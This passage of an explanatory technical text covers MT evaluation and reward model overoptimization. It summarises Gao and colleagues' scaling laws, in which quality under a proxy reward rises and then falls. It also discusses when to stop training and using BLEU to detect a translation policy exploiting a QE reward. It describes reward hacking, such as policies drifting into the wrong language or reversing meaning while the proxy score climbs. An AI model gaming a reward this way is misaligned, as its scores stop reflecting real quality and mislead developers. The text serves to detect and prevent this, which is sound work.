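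Ratings on a scale contain more information than wins and losses because they also show how much better one translation is than another. WMT compares the ratings two systems received on the same segments using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which accounts for the size of the differences. For English–Czech, 326 ratings per system were enough for this test to separate Gemini 2.5 Pro at 88.7 from Shy-hunyuan-MT at 87.1.

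### When to stop training

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, measures how quality changes as training continues. Human ratings of every checkpoint would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices between answers. They then optimised policies against the small models and measured the results with the large one, which they called the gold model.

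They measured how far a policy had moved by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from its starting point. This is the average, over the trained policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely the trained policy is to write each output than the starting one. With d = √KL, the gold score's gain over the starting policy followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for picking the best of n outputs, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

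The constants α and β depend on the reward model. In both formulas, quality rises and then falls, while the small model's own score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula on up to 1,000 outputs per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n it lies at d = α/(2β), and for reinforcement learning at d = exp(α/β − 1). The formulas also imply that stopping too late costs more than stopping too early, whatever the constants are:

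| Stopping point | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the peak's KL | 75% of the best gain | 85% of the best gain |
| At the peak | 100% | 100% |
| Four times the peak's KL | 0% | 61% |

A KL limit from one method doesn't carry over to another, because reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. A KL penalty, like the one in GRPO, didn't make the policy better at a given KL. It had the same effect as stopping earlier, although Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL.

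For quality to fall while the reward rises, the reward's errors must either grow as the policy produces more unusual text or include a few extreme values that training can find. Ordinary random errors would not cause this. If the reward is quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as quality, half of any gain in reward is real on average, so quality keeps rising with the reward.

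Later work supports the general shape more than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train directly on people's choices without a separate reward model, and measured quality by GPT-4's preferences. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well, but so did a quadratic in d. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* points out that the original study found no explicit law for how the amount of preference data affects the result.

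All these curves describe rewards learned from preferences, not BLEU or QE models. A policy trained on COMET-QE can get worse from the start, as one did in He and colleagues' work, and a fault that spreads through repeated selection can take over within a few rounds. Developers therefore can't rely on a smooth curve for warning. It is safer to save checkpoints often, stop training when the other family's score has fallen several times in a row or one of the counts jumps, and have people compare two or three earlier checkpoints.

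### BLEU as a check on a policy trained on QE

BLEU is hard to inflate by accident when the reward is a QE model, because the policy has no access to the test references and no fixed text matches thousands of different ones. If BLEU rises along with the QE score, the policy has probably not learned to copy sources, write in the wrong language or repeat itself. The policy may still reverse a sentence's meaning, since BLEU gives output B in the German example the same score as output A. The check also fails if the QE model was used to choose the references, as MetricX was for TranslateGemma's training data.

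A fall in BLEU is harder to interpret, because BLEU can fall when the translations get worse but also when the policy paraphrases correctly or improves on the references. In Shu and colleagues' Japanese run, it fell with little change in judged quality. Faulty references add to the uncertainty. Kim and colleagues found that wrong names in the references could reverse up to 8 of the 36 pairwise comparisons among nine systems.

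The size of the drop in BLEU or chrF helps to show whether the model is only paraphrasing or is exploiting the QE score. When NLLB began writing in the wrong language, chrF fell from 45 to 10, a drop that paraphrasing alone could hardly cause. If the drop is only a few points, the developer can have bilingual raters blindly compare the old and new translations of the sentences whose BLEU fell most. If the raters like the new translations at least as much, the drop came from paraphrasing. If they prefer the old ones, the QE score has been rewarding something other than quality, which the developer can identify from the sentences the raters marked down.
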